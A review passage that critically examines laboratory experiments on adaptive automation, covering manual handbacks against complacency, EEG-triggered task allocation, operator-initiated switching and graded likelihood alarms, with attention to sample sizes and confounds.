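A single link cannot fully explain complacency. It implies that an operator who never sees a fault never becomes complacent, which is hard to believe. It also cannot explain why people monitored better in 1993 when the automation's reliability varied, because the link's strength would follow the average failure rate and be about the same whether or not reliability varied. Farrell and Lewandowsky's full model reproduces that result. But matching known results supports a theory less than correctly predicting a new one, such as the best length for a period of manual control.

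## Laboratory experiments on handing a task back to the operator

People who briefly take over an automated task monitor it better once the automation resumes, a result that the learning model of complacency reproduces. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, with a simulation like the one in the 1993 complacency experiment. Participants again tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine dealt with engine faults and sometimes missed one.

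### The ten-minute handback

Participants worked through three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, after 40 minutes of automation, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. Members of a second group did so only if they had been missing too many failures, and a control group kept the automation on throughout. All three groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. Once the automation resumed, the first two groups detected significantly more failures than the control group.

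*The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of papers from a US Navy research programme, gives figures from an early account of this work. The 18 participants, none of them pilots, caught about 35% of the automation's failures before the handback. In the first ten minutes after it, the two handback groups caught about 60%, while the control group caught roughly 30%.

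The two kinds of handback worked about equally well, but they were probably almost the same treatment. In the performance-based group, people took over if they had caught fewer than 57% of the failures. The average was 35%, so most of them must have taken over. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether a system should adapt to the individual or follow a timetable.

The gain also faded as the gap between the groups narrowed over the remaining half hour. Morrison reports that detection declined at essentially the same rate as it had at first. The handback seems to have restored people's attention without changing how they monitored. Complacency took about 20 minutes to develop in the 1993 experiment, so one period of manual control may protect against it for roughly that long in this simulation.

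In a follow-up, people took the engine task back twice, with 20 minutes of automation in between. Their detection was better after the handbacks than before the first one. The researchers suggested that repeated handbacks could indefinitely keep monitoring from deteriorating, but two handbacks are weak evidence for that. On this schedule, a person would also do the automated task by hand a third of the time, which loses much of the benefit of automating it.

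Experienced pilots who took the task back for ten minutes also later detected significantly more failures than pilots who did not. They had less to regain than non-pilots, however. In a comparison of the two groups, eight pilots caught about 70% of malfunctions when they did the task by hand and about 55% of the failures when the automation did it.

A gain that fades within an hour is useful only if the automation fails before then. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a closely related experiment in which the automation missed either two or seven malfunctions every ten minutes. If failures were similarly frequent in the handback experiment, participants met the next one within minutes of giving up control. A supervisor whose automation fails once a year would almost certainly meet the next failure long after the gain had faded.

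The experiment does not show why the handback helped. It gave people practice at correcting faults, as the learning model requires, but it also gave them a break from routine and a warning that control was about to change. Pauses between sessions do not seem to have restored the control group's detection, which is some evidence that a break alone is not enough. A group that spent the ten minutes on an unrelated activity would have tested this better.

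### A failed repeat and a mixed one

The largest attempt to replicate the result failed. Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013), whose team included Mustapha Mouloua, one of the original researchers, tested 60 people in *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*. Four groups used either the original Multi-Attribute Task Battery or its successor, on a cathode-ray or flat screen, and took over the monitoring task midway. A fifth group used the original battery on a cathode-ray screen and never took over the task. Taking over the task had no significant effect on how many failures people detected, but the choice of battery did.

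The control group used only one combination of battery and screen, so the cleanest comparison is between two of the five groups, with about 12 people in each if the groups were equal in size. That is still twice as many as in the original, which had 18 people in three groups, or six in each on the same assumption. To reach the usual level of significance, a difference between two averages must be at least about 1.3 standard deviations with six people per group, and about 0.85 with 12. Small experiments that find an effect therefore tend to exaggerate it. The 2013 study would probably have detected an effect of 1.3 standard deviations but could easily have missed a moderate one. The handback effect is probably smaller or less dependable than the jump from 35% to 60% suggests.

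An experiment with 24 pilots, reported in the conference proceedings *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (edited by Scerbo and Mouloua, 1998), had a more favourable result. The pilots flew for an hour, with 20-minute phases of difficult, easy and difficult tracking to imitate the demands of take-off, cruise and landing. One group had automatic help with altitude in the difficult phases and took over the engine display for ten minutes in the easy phase. These pilots detected significantly more automation failures than a control group, and the advantage lasted through the final 20 minutes, when the automation was again monitoring the engines.

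In those final 20 minutes, the successful group also had help with altitude, which left them more attention for the engine display. The handback may have contributed little to the result by then, so the result is not clear evidence of a longer-lasting effect.

Another group in the same experiment received both measures at the wrong times, taking over the engine display when tracking was difficult and getting help with altitude when tracking was easy. This group did no better than the control group, even in the middle phase, after an early handback and with little else to do. Perhaps a handback helps only when a person has enough spare attention to learn from it. Alternatively, most of the successful group's benefit may have come from the help with altitude.

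### What switching costs

Switching might also harm performance just after people take a task back. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues (1991) tested for this in an experiment for the Navy with 24 young adults, most of them students. Those who used automation did all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, handed one task to the computer for ten minutes, then did all three by hand again. They repeated this half-hour cycle four times over two days. A control group never used automation and spent the middle ten minutes on an unrelated reaction-time task.

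The researchers made two comparisons. The first shows how people performed on their remaining tasks while the computer ran one, and the second shows how they performed on all the tasks after taking that one back. The starting values differ because the comparisons cover different sets of participants.

| Measure | By hand, then with another task automated | By hand, then by hand again after automation |
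|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 124.3 → 104.5 | 135.4 → 127.9 |
| Time to respond to an engine fault | 3.57 → 2.89 seconds | 3.79 → 3.47 seconds |
| Engine faults detected | 86.5% → 93.2% | 86.2% → 83.1% |
| Fuel error | 403 → 373 | 464 → 443 |

People performed better on average with one fewer task to do by hand, and they showed no significant loss after taking it back. Detection of engine faults dipped slightly, but the other three measures improved. Practice could have hidden a small loss, because the second manual period always came after the first. The control group provides a check on this, and Parasuraman and colleagues (1992) report that its changes were not significantly different. With six people in each group, this comparison rules out only a large loss.

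The result also covers only mild conditions. Control switched between the operator and the automation every ten minutes, so people could expect each switch, and nothing had gone wrong when it happened. Ten minutes is far too short for anyone to forget how to do a task.

Automating one task reliably improved performance on the others only in the first of the four half-hour cycles. After that, participants got better with practice at doing everything by hand, but barely improved with automation. This may be partly because detection of engine faults was approaching 100%, though response times could still have fallen and did not. Parasuraman and colleagues noted that participants had initially trained only on manual control, and suggested that people need specific training in supervising automation. Practice reduced the benefit of having less to do, but the experiment had no group with continuous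 automation, so it cannot show whether practice also weakens the effect that handing a task back has on monitoring.

The same study provides slight evidence that people may pay more attention to automation when they expect questions about it. The automated tasks included minor irregularities, such as a slow response to a fault, and after some spells the researchers asked participants how many they had noticed. The answers rose from about 30% of the true number after the first cycle to nearly 60% after the last, which the researchers attributed to participants learning that a question might come. The measure is crude, since participants could simply guess a higher number.

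Very frequent switching does appear to worsen performance. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, the computer took over tracking for two minutes at a time, between three and ten times in a 20-minute session. Performance on all three measures was worse with more switches. The analysis was preliminary, and in half the sessions participants chose when to switch, so people who were struggling may have switched more often. In the other sessions, the computer repeated a pattern that a different participant had chosen, which removes this problem, but the reported trend combines both kinds of session.

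### Alternating control or changing the level of automation

In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) examined awareness of the situation more directly than a test of whether operators notice a failed gauge. They studied the alternation of control together with the level of automation. Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, appears to describe the same experiment.

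Thirty people ran a control simulation while monitoring a separate gauge. The experiment varied both the level of automation and the share of time it was on, so that their effects could be separated. The level ranged from a computer that carried out the person's decisions to one that did everything. The automation was on for 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 100% of the time, and the person had manual control for the rest.

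| What varied | Performance on the main task and situation awareness | Workload and monitoring of the separate gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Level of automation | Significant effect | Little effect |
| Share of time automated | Little effect by comparison | Main influence |

Operators' understanding therefore depended more on how much the computer did when it was on than on how often they took over. This seriously challenges the idea that periods of manual control keep people informed. It also fits the 1996 result better than it first appears to, because the handback experiment measured detection of failures in the automated task, which depends more on looking at the right display than on understanding the wider situation.

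The dissertation also associates the best overall functioning with automation that stayed on 100% of the time, probably because people had more attention left for the separate gauge. Relieving the operator in this way is useful, but it does not show that the operator was keeping track of the automation. The effects of level and schedule also interacted. Performance was best at the "batch processing" level, in which the person decides and the computer carries out the decisions, but this level did not work best when it was on continuously, so a designer cannot safely choose a level from one experiment and a schedule from another.

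People understood the situation better when the computer helped with decisions than when it took over monitoring or carrying out actions. This seems to conflict with the 2014 meta-analysis's advice to keep people involved in choosing actions, although a person can still make the decision when the computer helps with it.

An earlier and much smaller experiment by Kaber and Jennifer Riley, published in Scerbo and Mouloua's proceedings, switched control according to the operator's workload. Participants had to eliminate targets moving towards the centre of a radar-like display before the targets reached it or collided, while also watching a gauge. If a participant's detection of gauge deviations fell more than 20% below its usual level, they received a message to automate the target task. When detection recovered, they received another to return to manual control. Some participants had to follow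 these messages, while others could ignore them.

Everyone eliminated more targets with automation than by hand. Those who had to obey the messages performed better during manual control than those who could choose, and they appeared to have a lower workload while the automation was on. But only six students took part in the main test, after four others had helped set the threshold. The messages also appeared on the same screen as the gauge, so people who had to obey them had more reason to look there and would notice more gauge deviations, which Kaber and Riley counted as lower workload. They offer much the same explanation.

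Neither group used continuous automation, so the experiment cannot show whether alternating control is better than leaving the automation on. Its most relevant observation is that participants who could ignore the messages saw little need to return to manual control. Kaber and Riley worried that operators may not realise they are losing touch with a task.

These experiments support the narrow claim that a short period of manual control can help people notice failures in the same task for perhaps half an hour, although the effect did not appear in the largest repeat. They give much weaker support to any claim about understanding, because the share of manual time made little difference to awareness in the experiment that varied it.

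### What the 2025 meta-analysis adds

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies published since 2000, so the analysis excludes the original handback experiment. It uses Hedges' g, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the groups' standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Positive values favour adaptive automation.

| Outcome | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval | Share of the comparison group that the average adaptive user would outdo |
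|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 | About 64% |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 | About 62% |
| Workload (positive means lower) | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | About 69% |

The last column assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. These effects are useful if they come from adaptation, but the comparison groups make it impossible to tell whether they do. Johnson combines groups that used static automation, which never changed, with groups that did everything by hand.

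A study that compares adaptive automation only with manual work cannot separate the benefit of adapting from the benefit of having some automation. Suppose people rate their workload at 70 when they work by hand and 40 when a computer does part of the work all the time. An adaptive system that is on for half the time might produce a rating of 55, which is 15 points better than manual work and 15 points worse than static automation. The study would report a large benefit, but a timer that switched the automation on for half of each hour could produce the same one.

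To isolate the effect of handing a task back, an experiment must include a comparison with automation that stays on, as the 1996 experiment did. To isolate the value of responding to the operator's state, it must also include a system that makes just as many changes, for just as long, at times unrelated to that state. Comparisons with manual control can make adaptive automation look worse than it is, because people who do everything by hand may be unusually well informed. A supervisor with adaptive automation could know less than they do and still know more than one with static automation.

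Some of the pooled studies made the right comparison. Johnson describes experiments from 2011 by Ewart de Visser and Raja Parasuraman, in which people working with robots reported a lower workload with adaptive help than with either static automation or none. This is good evidence that adaptive help reduces workload, but not that it improves engagement. Performance results were less consistent, with people working faster or more accurately in only about half of the studies.

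The analysis is also hard to check. Johnson planned to report how much the results varied between studies but gives no figures. Johnson also doesn't list the 35 studies, so readers cannot tell which ones had static comparison groups. All three confidence intervals extend exactly 0.25 either side of the average, which is surprising for outcomes that different studies measured in different ways. The reference list gives Kaber and Endsley's 2004 paper the title of an earlier one, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, which reports a different experiment.

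The safety result is the most relevant to supervisory disengagement, but it combines situation awareness, detection of critical events and recovery from failures. The average of 0.30 could come from people looking more often, understanding more or reacting better. The lower end of the interval, 0.05, would be a negligible improvement in any of the three measures.

The evidence on skill is weaker still. None of the 35 studies measured whether people retained their skills over the long term. Two tested how well people did the task by hand after using adaptive automation. One found no significant difference from people who had used static automation, and the other suggested a slight decline in manual performance. Neither result supports Johnson's conclusion that well-designed adaptive automation improves performance while "safeguarding skills". The experience of airline pilots who practise flying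 by hand is more informative about long-term skill.

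## Laboratory experiments on who or what triggers the change

The 1996 handback experiment could not show whether a system should hand tasks back on a fixed schedule or in response to the individual operator. Other experiments have tested this more directly by using the operator's brain activity as the trigger or by letting operators make the switch themselves.

### The brain-signal loop

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records small voltages on the scalp, which software can split into frequency bands. As people become more engaged in a task, power in the beta band (13 to 22 cycles per second) tends to rise, while power in the slower alpha band (8 to 13) and theta band (4 to 8) falls. At NASA, Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, used this pattern in a system that moves tasks between person and machine. Later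 experiments applied it to the tracking task of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, with this index:

engagement index = 20 × beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

Suppose beta makes up 20% of the recorded power, and alpha and theta 25% each. The index is 20 × 20 ÷ 50, or 8. If beta rises to 25% and the other two fall to 20% each, the index rises to 12.5. The software calculates the index over the past 20 seconds, updates it every two seconds and compares it with the person's own average. The constant multiplier of 20 applies to both the index and the average, so it doesn't affect the decisions.

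The system automates tracking when the index is above the person's average and has the person track by hand when it is below. Engineers call this negative feedback, because each change should push engagement back towards the average. Under positive feedback, the person tracks by hand when already highly engaged, and the system takes over when engagement is low.

Pope and colleagues used negative and positive feedback to choose among four candidate indices of engagement. An index that tracks engagement should make the system stable under negative feedback and unstable under positive feedback, and beta ÷ (alpha + theta) did this best. Their original system responded to whether the index was rising or falling, so it could automate a task for someone whose engagement had risen slightly but was still low. Comparing the index with the person's average avoids this.

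The test shows that the index changes when a person takes on or gives up a task, but it does not show what the person is attending to. In *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, Vogl (2026) makes the more general point that detecting a change in an operator's condition does not establish what the change means or whether the automation should intervene.

### Testing the loop against yoked controls

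The loop switches tasks very often, and frequent switching might affect performance whatever triggers it. *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001) cites a 1995 experiment, involving no brain signal, in which six pilots tracked better when control alternated every 15 seconds than every 30 or 60. An experiment on the loop therefore needs yoked controls, who receive a recording of another person's switches at the same times, regardless of their own EEG.

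Several early successes lacked this comparison. Bailey and colleagues point out that Frederick Freeman's experiments compared negative feedback with positive feedback, which pushes engagement to extremes and should be easy to outperform. Another study found that tracking was about 15% better with the loop than with fully manual control, but regular breaks from tracking might have produced the same gain without EEG.

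In the stronger 2001 experiment, Prinzel and colleagues divided 36 students equally among a loop group, a yoked group and a group that received the same number of switches at random times. Everyone tracked a target while counting occasional high tones among low ones for 16 minutes under each kind of feedback. Under negative feedback, the loop switched tracking 69 times on average, or about once every 14 seconds.

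Averaged over both kinds of feedback, tracking error was 8.6 with the loop, 11.1 in the yoked group and 10.5 in the random group. Workload ratings were 64, 88 and 88. The advantage came from negative feedback, under which people using the loop also counted the tones more accurately. Their brain response about 300 milliseconds after each high tone was twice as large as in the other groups. This supports the ratings, because the response tends to shrink as workload rises and people cannot easily adjust it to please an experimenter.

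The difference in workload is surprisingly large. If the kind of feedback made no difference to the two control groups, the averages imply a workload rating of about 41 for people using the loop under negative feedback, against 88 for people who had the same switches at the wrong moments. Each group had only 12 people, so the result needs repeating. The comparison also cannot show whether well-timed switches helped or badly timed ones did harm.

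But Bailey and colleagues, who included three of the same researchers, later found that the loop did not significantly improve performance on any task or reduce workload compared with yoked controls. They tested 40 students and analysed the results of 36. The tasks were much like those in the 1996 experiment, with an automatic routine that missed either 10% or 35% of the faults on four gauges.

People using the loop caught 87% of the automation's failures, against 77% in the yoked group. That difference is about 0.4 standard deviations, and with 18 people in each group it would have needed to be nearly 0.7 to be statistically significant. The experiment could easily have missed a useful effect, but it gives little support for one as large as the 2001 result.

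The loop also returned the wrong task to people for countering complacency. In the 1996 experiment, people took over the engine monitoring they had been neglecting. In this experiment, the loop switched control of tracking, while the automatic routine corrected the gauges throughout. If monitoring improves because people practise correcting faults, as the learning model implies, more tracking would not help and would compete with the gauges for attention.

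The one encouraging result concerned situation awareness, which the researchers measured by asking people to recall readings from instruments around the edge of the screen. They had already used a questionnaire about attitudes to automation to divide participants into those more and less prone to complacency. In the yoked group, the more complacent half remembered less than the other half, but this was not so in the group with the loop. Bailey and colleagues concluded that the loop may help complacent people. However, the significant differences they list are between complacent people in the yoked group and less complacent people in both groups. They list none between complacent people with and without the loop, the most important comparison. The questions also tested whether people had seen the instruments, not whether they understood what the automation was doing.

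### Other signals and other ways of responding

Later work used EEG triggers in more realistic settings. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (2016) describes an application to air traffic control, but its aim is to relieve overloaded controllers rather than re-engage those with too little to do.

The value of a trigger also depends on how much work the system transfers in response. Lagu's *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems* compared two triggers, performance and heart rate, each combined with either a complete or a partial transfer of the work. Adaptive allocation reduced errors overall, but heart rate combined with partial transfers produced about 114% more errors than the other combinations, which did not differ significantly from one another. Testing heart rate with only one kind of transfer could therefore have been misleading. A second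 experiment found no strong evidence that the level of automation settled within 30 minutes, so operators of such a system may have to follow continual changes for a long time.

### Letting operators switch for themselves

In their second experiment, Bailey and colleagues gave another 40 students the same tasks without the EEG and again analysed data from 36. Half could press a key to automate tracking for ten seconds, the average length of an automated period in the first experiment. The other half were yoked to them, so their tracking was automated on the schedules the first half had produced.

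| Average result | Brain loop | Yoked to the loop | Own choice | Yoked to own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation failures detected | 87% | 77% | 89% | 82% |
| Instrument readings recalled | 68% | 61% | 64% | 71% |
| Tracking error | 29.8 | 28.1 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
| Fuel error | 160 | 146 | 183 | 128 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |

The only significant differences between each group and its yoked controls were in fuel error and workload in the second experiment. People who chose for themselves when to switch had larger fuel errors and reported more workload. Most of them automated tracking only about 7% of the time, but their yoked partners had equally little automation and reported far less workload. The extra effort therefore seems to have come from judging when to switch and pressing the key, rather than from doing more work by hand.

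Bailey and colleagues also compared the two experiments and found workload 20% lower with the brain loop than with manual switching. This difference may overstate how much workload manual switching adds in general, because automation lapsed after ten seconds and a person who wanted a minute of it had to press the key six times. The researchers acknowledged that a longer period might have suited people better. People who switched more often also tracked worse, but switching may not have been the cause, since those who were struggling had more reason to ask for help.

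Participants who controlled the changes were no worse at catching the automation's failures, and on average they caught slightly more than any other group. Having control tired them, but there is no sign that it made them complacent.

### The dispute over authority

Results like these support adaptive systems because those systems demand less effort. Advocates of adaptable systems care more about keeping the operator in control. Calhoun (2022) sides with them, calling adaptable systems the forefront of human-automation teaming in the title of *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*.

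Whether people will take a task back without being made to matters a great deal for supervisory disengagement. *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001) describes a pilot study in which a computer automated a gauge-monitoring task when performance dropped, and the operator decided when to resume it. Operators tended to leave it automated. Kaber and Riley's participants, who could ignore messages telling them to return to manual control, also saw little need to return. Bailey's participants, by contrast, hardly used the automation they had.

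These findings are consistent with each other if people mostly leave a task in its default mode, whether manual or automated. Tracking in Bailey's experiment was manual unless someone pressed a key, whereas in the other two studies people had to act to end the automation. If this explanation is right, adaptable automation will keep people involved where manual work is the default, but will do little to involve them on a long flight or in a control room, where automation is the default and disengagement is most likely.

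Letting the computer make every change can lead to more mode errors, in which people respond to a task the computer is already handling. Montgomery tested 17 students who controlled the levels of two reservoirs while monitoring gauges and responding to coloured bars. Overall performance was best when the computer automated the gauges and the person took them back, with the computer assessing performance on both the main task and the monitoring. But this result depended on heavy use of automation. People also made more mode errors with the gauges, especially when the computer switched in both directions.

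In a second experiment, the computer signalled when to switch and the operator made the change. This reduced mode errors. Another modification required performance to keep changing after it had crossed the threshold. This improved overall results without heavy use of automation, but made monitoring slightly worse.

Another compromise is to base authority on the operator's performance. *Towards Mixed-Initiative Human–Robot Interaction* (2020) recommends returning a robot to manual control when its operator is scoring well, to maintain engagement and skill, and automating it when the operator is scoring badly, to prevent overload. This makes sense during an emergency. As a long-term policy, however, it gives the most practice to the operators who need it least, and weak operators may never improve.

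### Suggestions and forced changes among Army pilots

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), a US Army report, compares a system that suggests changes with one that imposes them. The study recruited 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flying hours, and used the Army's version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery in four ten-minute blocks.

A computer model triggered the changes by giving each combination of tasks a workload score. When the score rose above an upper threshold, the system proposed automating a task, and when the score fell below a lower threshold, it proposed returning a task to the pilot. In the voluntary condition, a switch changed colour to show the suggestion, and the pilot decided. In the forced condition, the system made the change and the pilot could not overrule it. In half the blocks, an extra panel showed the estimated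 workload and the thresholds behind the decisions.

The researchers paused the simulation to test situation awareness, scoring perception, comprehension and projection (anticipating what comes next) separately.

| Average result | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
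| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score for responding to warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Workload as pilots rated it (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Voluntary changes clearly improved comprehension. They did not significantly raise workload, unlike the unaided choices in Bailey's experiment, perhaps because the pilots did not have to work out when they needed help. Some of the comprehension questions were about which tasks had recently been automated, and this is easier to remember for someone who operated the switches. Knowing this should prevent mode errors, but it is only part of understanding what the automation is doing. Perception was also significantly worse with voluntary changes.

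Vogl and colleagues also concluded that voluntary changes made pilots' trust in the automation better calibrated, meaning closer to what its reliability justified. Their main evidence is that pilots looked less at tasks while those tasks were automated. Only the difference for fuel management was significant, and a questionnaire about trust showed no significant difference. Looking less is a sign of greater trust, but whether that trust was well calibrated depends on how much checking the automation needed. It needed a good deal, because the designers had set it to perform at about 80%, roughly as well as a novice. Looking less could also be the beginning of complacency, and the ten-minute blocks were too short to tell.

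The conclusion about the explanatory panel is more doubtful. Vogl and colleagues report that it raised workload, and advise hiding such information during demanding flight. They base this on a significant effect of the panel in a combined analysis of ten measures. But when the measures were analyzed separately, only multitasking efficiency and responses to warning lights differed significantly, and the averages for both were better with the panel. Pilots' own ratings barely changed. The researchers also report better projection without the panel, although the average scores were much higher with it. The analysis merged the measures into composite scores whose signs are arbitrary, so a reversed sign might explain the discrepancy. Until someone resolves it, the experiment is poor evidence against explaining the automation to its operators.

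Researchers have also suggested showing explanations on demand. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea by letting people supervising uncrewed vehicles choose how much the automation explained. More explanation helped people judge when to rely on the automation, but choosing the amount worked no better than a fixed setting. Tatasciore and colleagues also note that fuller explanations usually improve these judgements but can make people more inclined to agree with the automation's advice.

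## Laboratory experiments on graded and likelihood alarms

An alarm system lets a supervisor turn to other work and come back when something needs attention. This works only if people respond to alarms, and often they don't, because most alarms for rare events are false. Designers grade alarms to show which ones most deserve a response, but people may take a weak alarm as permission to do nothing.

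### Why most alarms for rare events are false

Signal detection theory applies to alarm systems as well as to human observers. A sensor can give the same reading whether or not there is a fault, so no threshold separates the two cases perfectly. A low threshold catches more faults but also produces more false alarms. Designers usually set it low because they worry more about missed faults than about false alarms.

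Suppose a system makes 10,000 checks and a fault is present in 1% of them. Its alarm sounds for 95% of faults and 10% of normal cases. That is 95 of the 100 faults and 990 of the 9,900 normal cases, so only 95 of its 1,085 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. This share, called the positive predictive value, is low because normal cases are 99 times as common as faults. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) gives an airport example in which threats are also present in 1% of cases and the false-alarm rate is 5%, and still only 16% of alarms are correct.

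A likelihood alarm divides these alarms with a second, higher threshold. Readings above it produce a red alert, and readings between the two thresholds produce an amber alert. In this example, red alerts catch 73% of faults with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and amber alerts catch another 22% with a false-alarm rate of 9%.

| Level | Faults | Normal cases | Chance that a fault is present |
|---|---|---|---|
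| Red | 73 | 99 | 42% |
| Amber | 22 | 891 | 2% |
| Green (no alert) | 5 | 8,910 | 0.06% |

Grading only sorts the alerts and does not improve the sensor. The system still produces 1,085 alerts for 95 faults, and its sensitivity, d′, is about 2.9 whichever threshold one uses to calculate it.

An operator who ignores amber has 172 alerts to check instead of 1,085, but misses 22% of the faults. About one amber alert in 41 is genuine, so checking them all is worthwhile only if missing a fault is more than about 41 times as bad as making a check. For the ungraded alarm, the threshold is about 11 times. If a missed fault is 20 times as bad as a check, the operator should therefore answer every ungraded alarm but ignore amber. At 100 times, the operator should check amber alerts too.

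This reasoning applies to likelihood alarms but not to every graded alarm. A severity alarm ranks faults by their consequences. A trivial fault can be certain while a disastrous one is unlikely, so a single colour scale cannot show both severity and likelihood. With a staged alarm, such as a collision warning or the escalating reminders in some cars, ignoring the early stages may do little harm because a stronger alert follows if the situation worsens. An operator who ignores an amber likelihood alarm, however, may miss the fault altogether.

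### Compliance, reliance and the cry-wolf effect

People who have experienced many false alarms respond more slowly to later alarms or stop responding. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, and it is closely related to alarm fatigue in hospitals. The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means relaxing when it is silent. Meyer expected false alarms mainly to reduce compliance and missed faults mainly to reduce reliance, although some experiments have found that false alarms reduce both.

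Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, measured the cry-wolf effect in a simulated chemical plant. The 56 students in their first experiment did sums to order chemicals while an alarm system checked the quality of containers. They had to decide whether to rework each container without being able to check whether an alarm was right. The share of alarms that were genuine ranged from 10% to 90%, depending on the group.

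By the second half of the experiment, people answered about 16% of alarms when 10% were genuine, and almost all of them when 70% or 90% were. In the groups where half the alarms or fewer were genuine, 16 of the 35 participants ignored more than 90% of alarms, and three answered nearly all. The other 16 answered some and ignored others, often at a rate close to the share of genuine alarms or a little above it. Researchers call this strategy probability matching. It is a poor compromise, because a person who cannot tell genuine alarms from false ones does best to answer all of them or none, depending on how serious each kind of error is.

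In this experiment, ignoring alarms that were usually false was a good strategy, because a needless repair lost as many points as a missed fault. Ignoring them also left more time for ordering chemicals. The cry-wolf effect can therefore be a reasonable response to an alarm system, so telling people to take every alarm seriously may not prevent it.

### Gains on strong alarms, losses on weak ones

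Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarms in 1988. In their experiment, people did a tracking task while judging whether a set of four numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. A monitoring system indicated how likely a signal was, using either colours or a synthetic voice. They concluded that such alarms can help people divide their attention and do not necessarily increase attentional load. But only four people took part, and the graded alarms improved decisions only when tracking was difficult.

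Bustamante and Bliss (2005) ran a larger test, reported in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*. Thirty students did the tracking and fuel tasks of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, with a second screen to one side for engine alarms. To respond to an alarm, they turned to that screen and called up the engine readings. Each student worked for half an hour with an ordinary alarm and half an hour with a likelihood alarm. Each alarm gave 100 alerts, 18 of them genuine. The likelihood alarm divided its alerts into 16 strong ones, 14 of them genuine, and 84 weak ones, four of them genuine.

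| Alerts that people responded to | Ordinary alarm | Likelihood alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine alerts | 56% | 80% |
| False alerts | 54% | 27% |
| All alerts | 54% | 37% |

The advantage for genuine alerts was greatest when the other tasks were hardest. Bustamante and Bliss do not give separate response rates for strong and weak alerts, but these can be estimated from the totals. If people could not tell true alerts from false ones of the same strength, they answered about 96% of strong alerts and 25% of weak ones. They would therefore have responded to about six more of the 14 faults that triggered strong alerts and about one fewer of the four that triggered weak alerts. People neglected weak alerts more, but this caused few additional missed faults because few faults triggered weak alerts.

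*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, describes an earlier Berlin experiment by two of them in which the balance was less favourable. It used the chemical plant simulation, with 100 containers and a fault in about 30 of them. Each system gave 68 alerts, about 29 of them genuine. In the graded version, 14 of the genuine alerts were red and about 15 were amber. Red alerts were correct 88% of the time and amber alerts 29%.

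When people could not check the alerts, those with the ordinary alarm answered about 70% of them. Those with the graded alarm answered 99% of red alerts but only 31% of amber ones. At those rates, grading would lead people to repair about four more of the faults behind red alerts and six fewer of those behind amber ones, so the total number of faults repaired would fall from about 20 to between 18 and 19. The benefit would be fewer needless repairs, which would drop from about 27 to 13.

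In Bustamante and Bliss's experiment, 78% of the detected faults triggered a strong alert, compared with 48% in the Berlin experiment, where the sensor was much less accurate. If people answer every strong alert and no weak ones, grading helps them catch more faults only if they used to answer fewer than 78% of ungraded alarms in the first case, or 48% in the second. A graded alarm therefore improves safety most when the sensor is accurate and people have been ignoring many of its alarms, and mainly saves work when the sensor is poor.

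### Do more levels help?

Another alert level might reduce the losses by separating the more credible weak alerts from the rest. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested this with 44 students, who used the same plant simulation and again could not check the alerts. One group had an ordinary alarm, one had two levels (red and yellow) and one had three (red, amber and yellow). All three systems gave 68 alerts. With two levels, yellow was right 29% of the time, like amber in the earlier experiment. With three, amber was right half the time and yellow 18% of the time.

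| System | Alerts answered, out of 68 | Faults repaired (estimate) | Needless repairs (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm | 38 | 16 | 22 |
| Red and yellow | 28 | 17 | 11 |
| Red, amber and yellow | 29 | 20 | 9 |

The estimates combine the number of answers at each level with how often that level was right. People made significantly fewer wrong decisions with two alert levels than with one, and fewer still with three. The measured improvement was in needless repairs. The number of missed faults did not differ significantly between the groups, although with groups of about 15, a difference of three or four faults could easily go undetected. Performance on the ordering task did not differ either.

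People with three levels answered all 16 red alerts and 12 of the 18 amber ones, but only one of the 34 yellow ones. They were treating yellow much like green. If so, an ordinary alarm with a threshold above the yellow range should work just as well.

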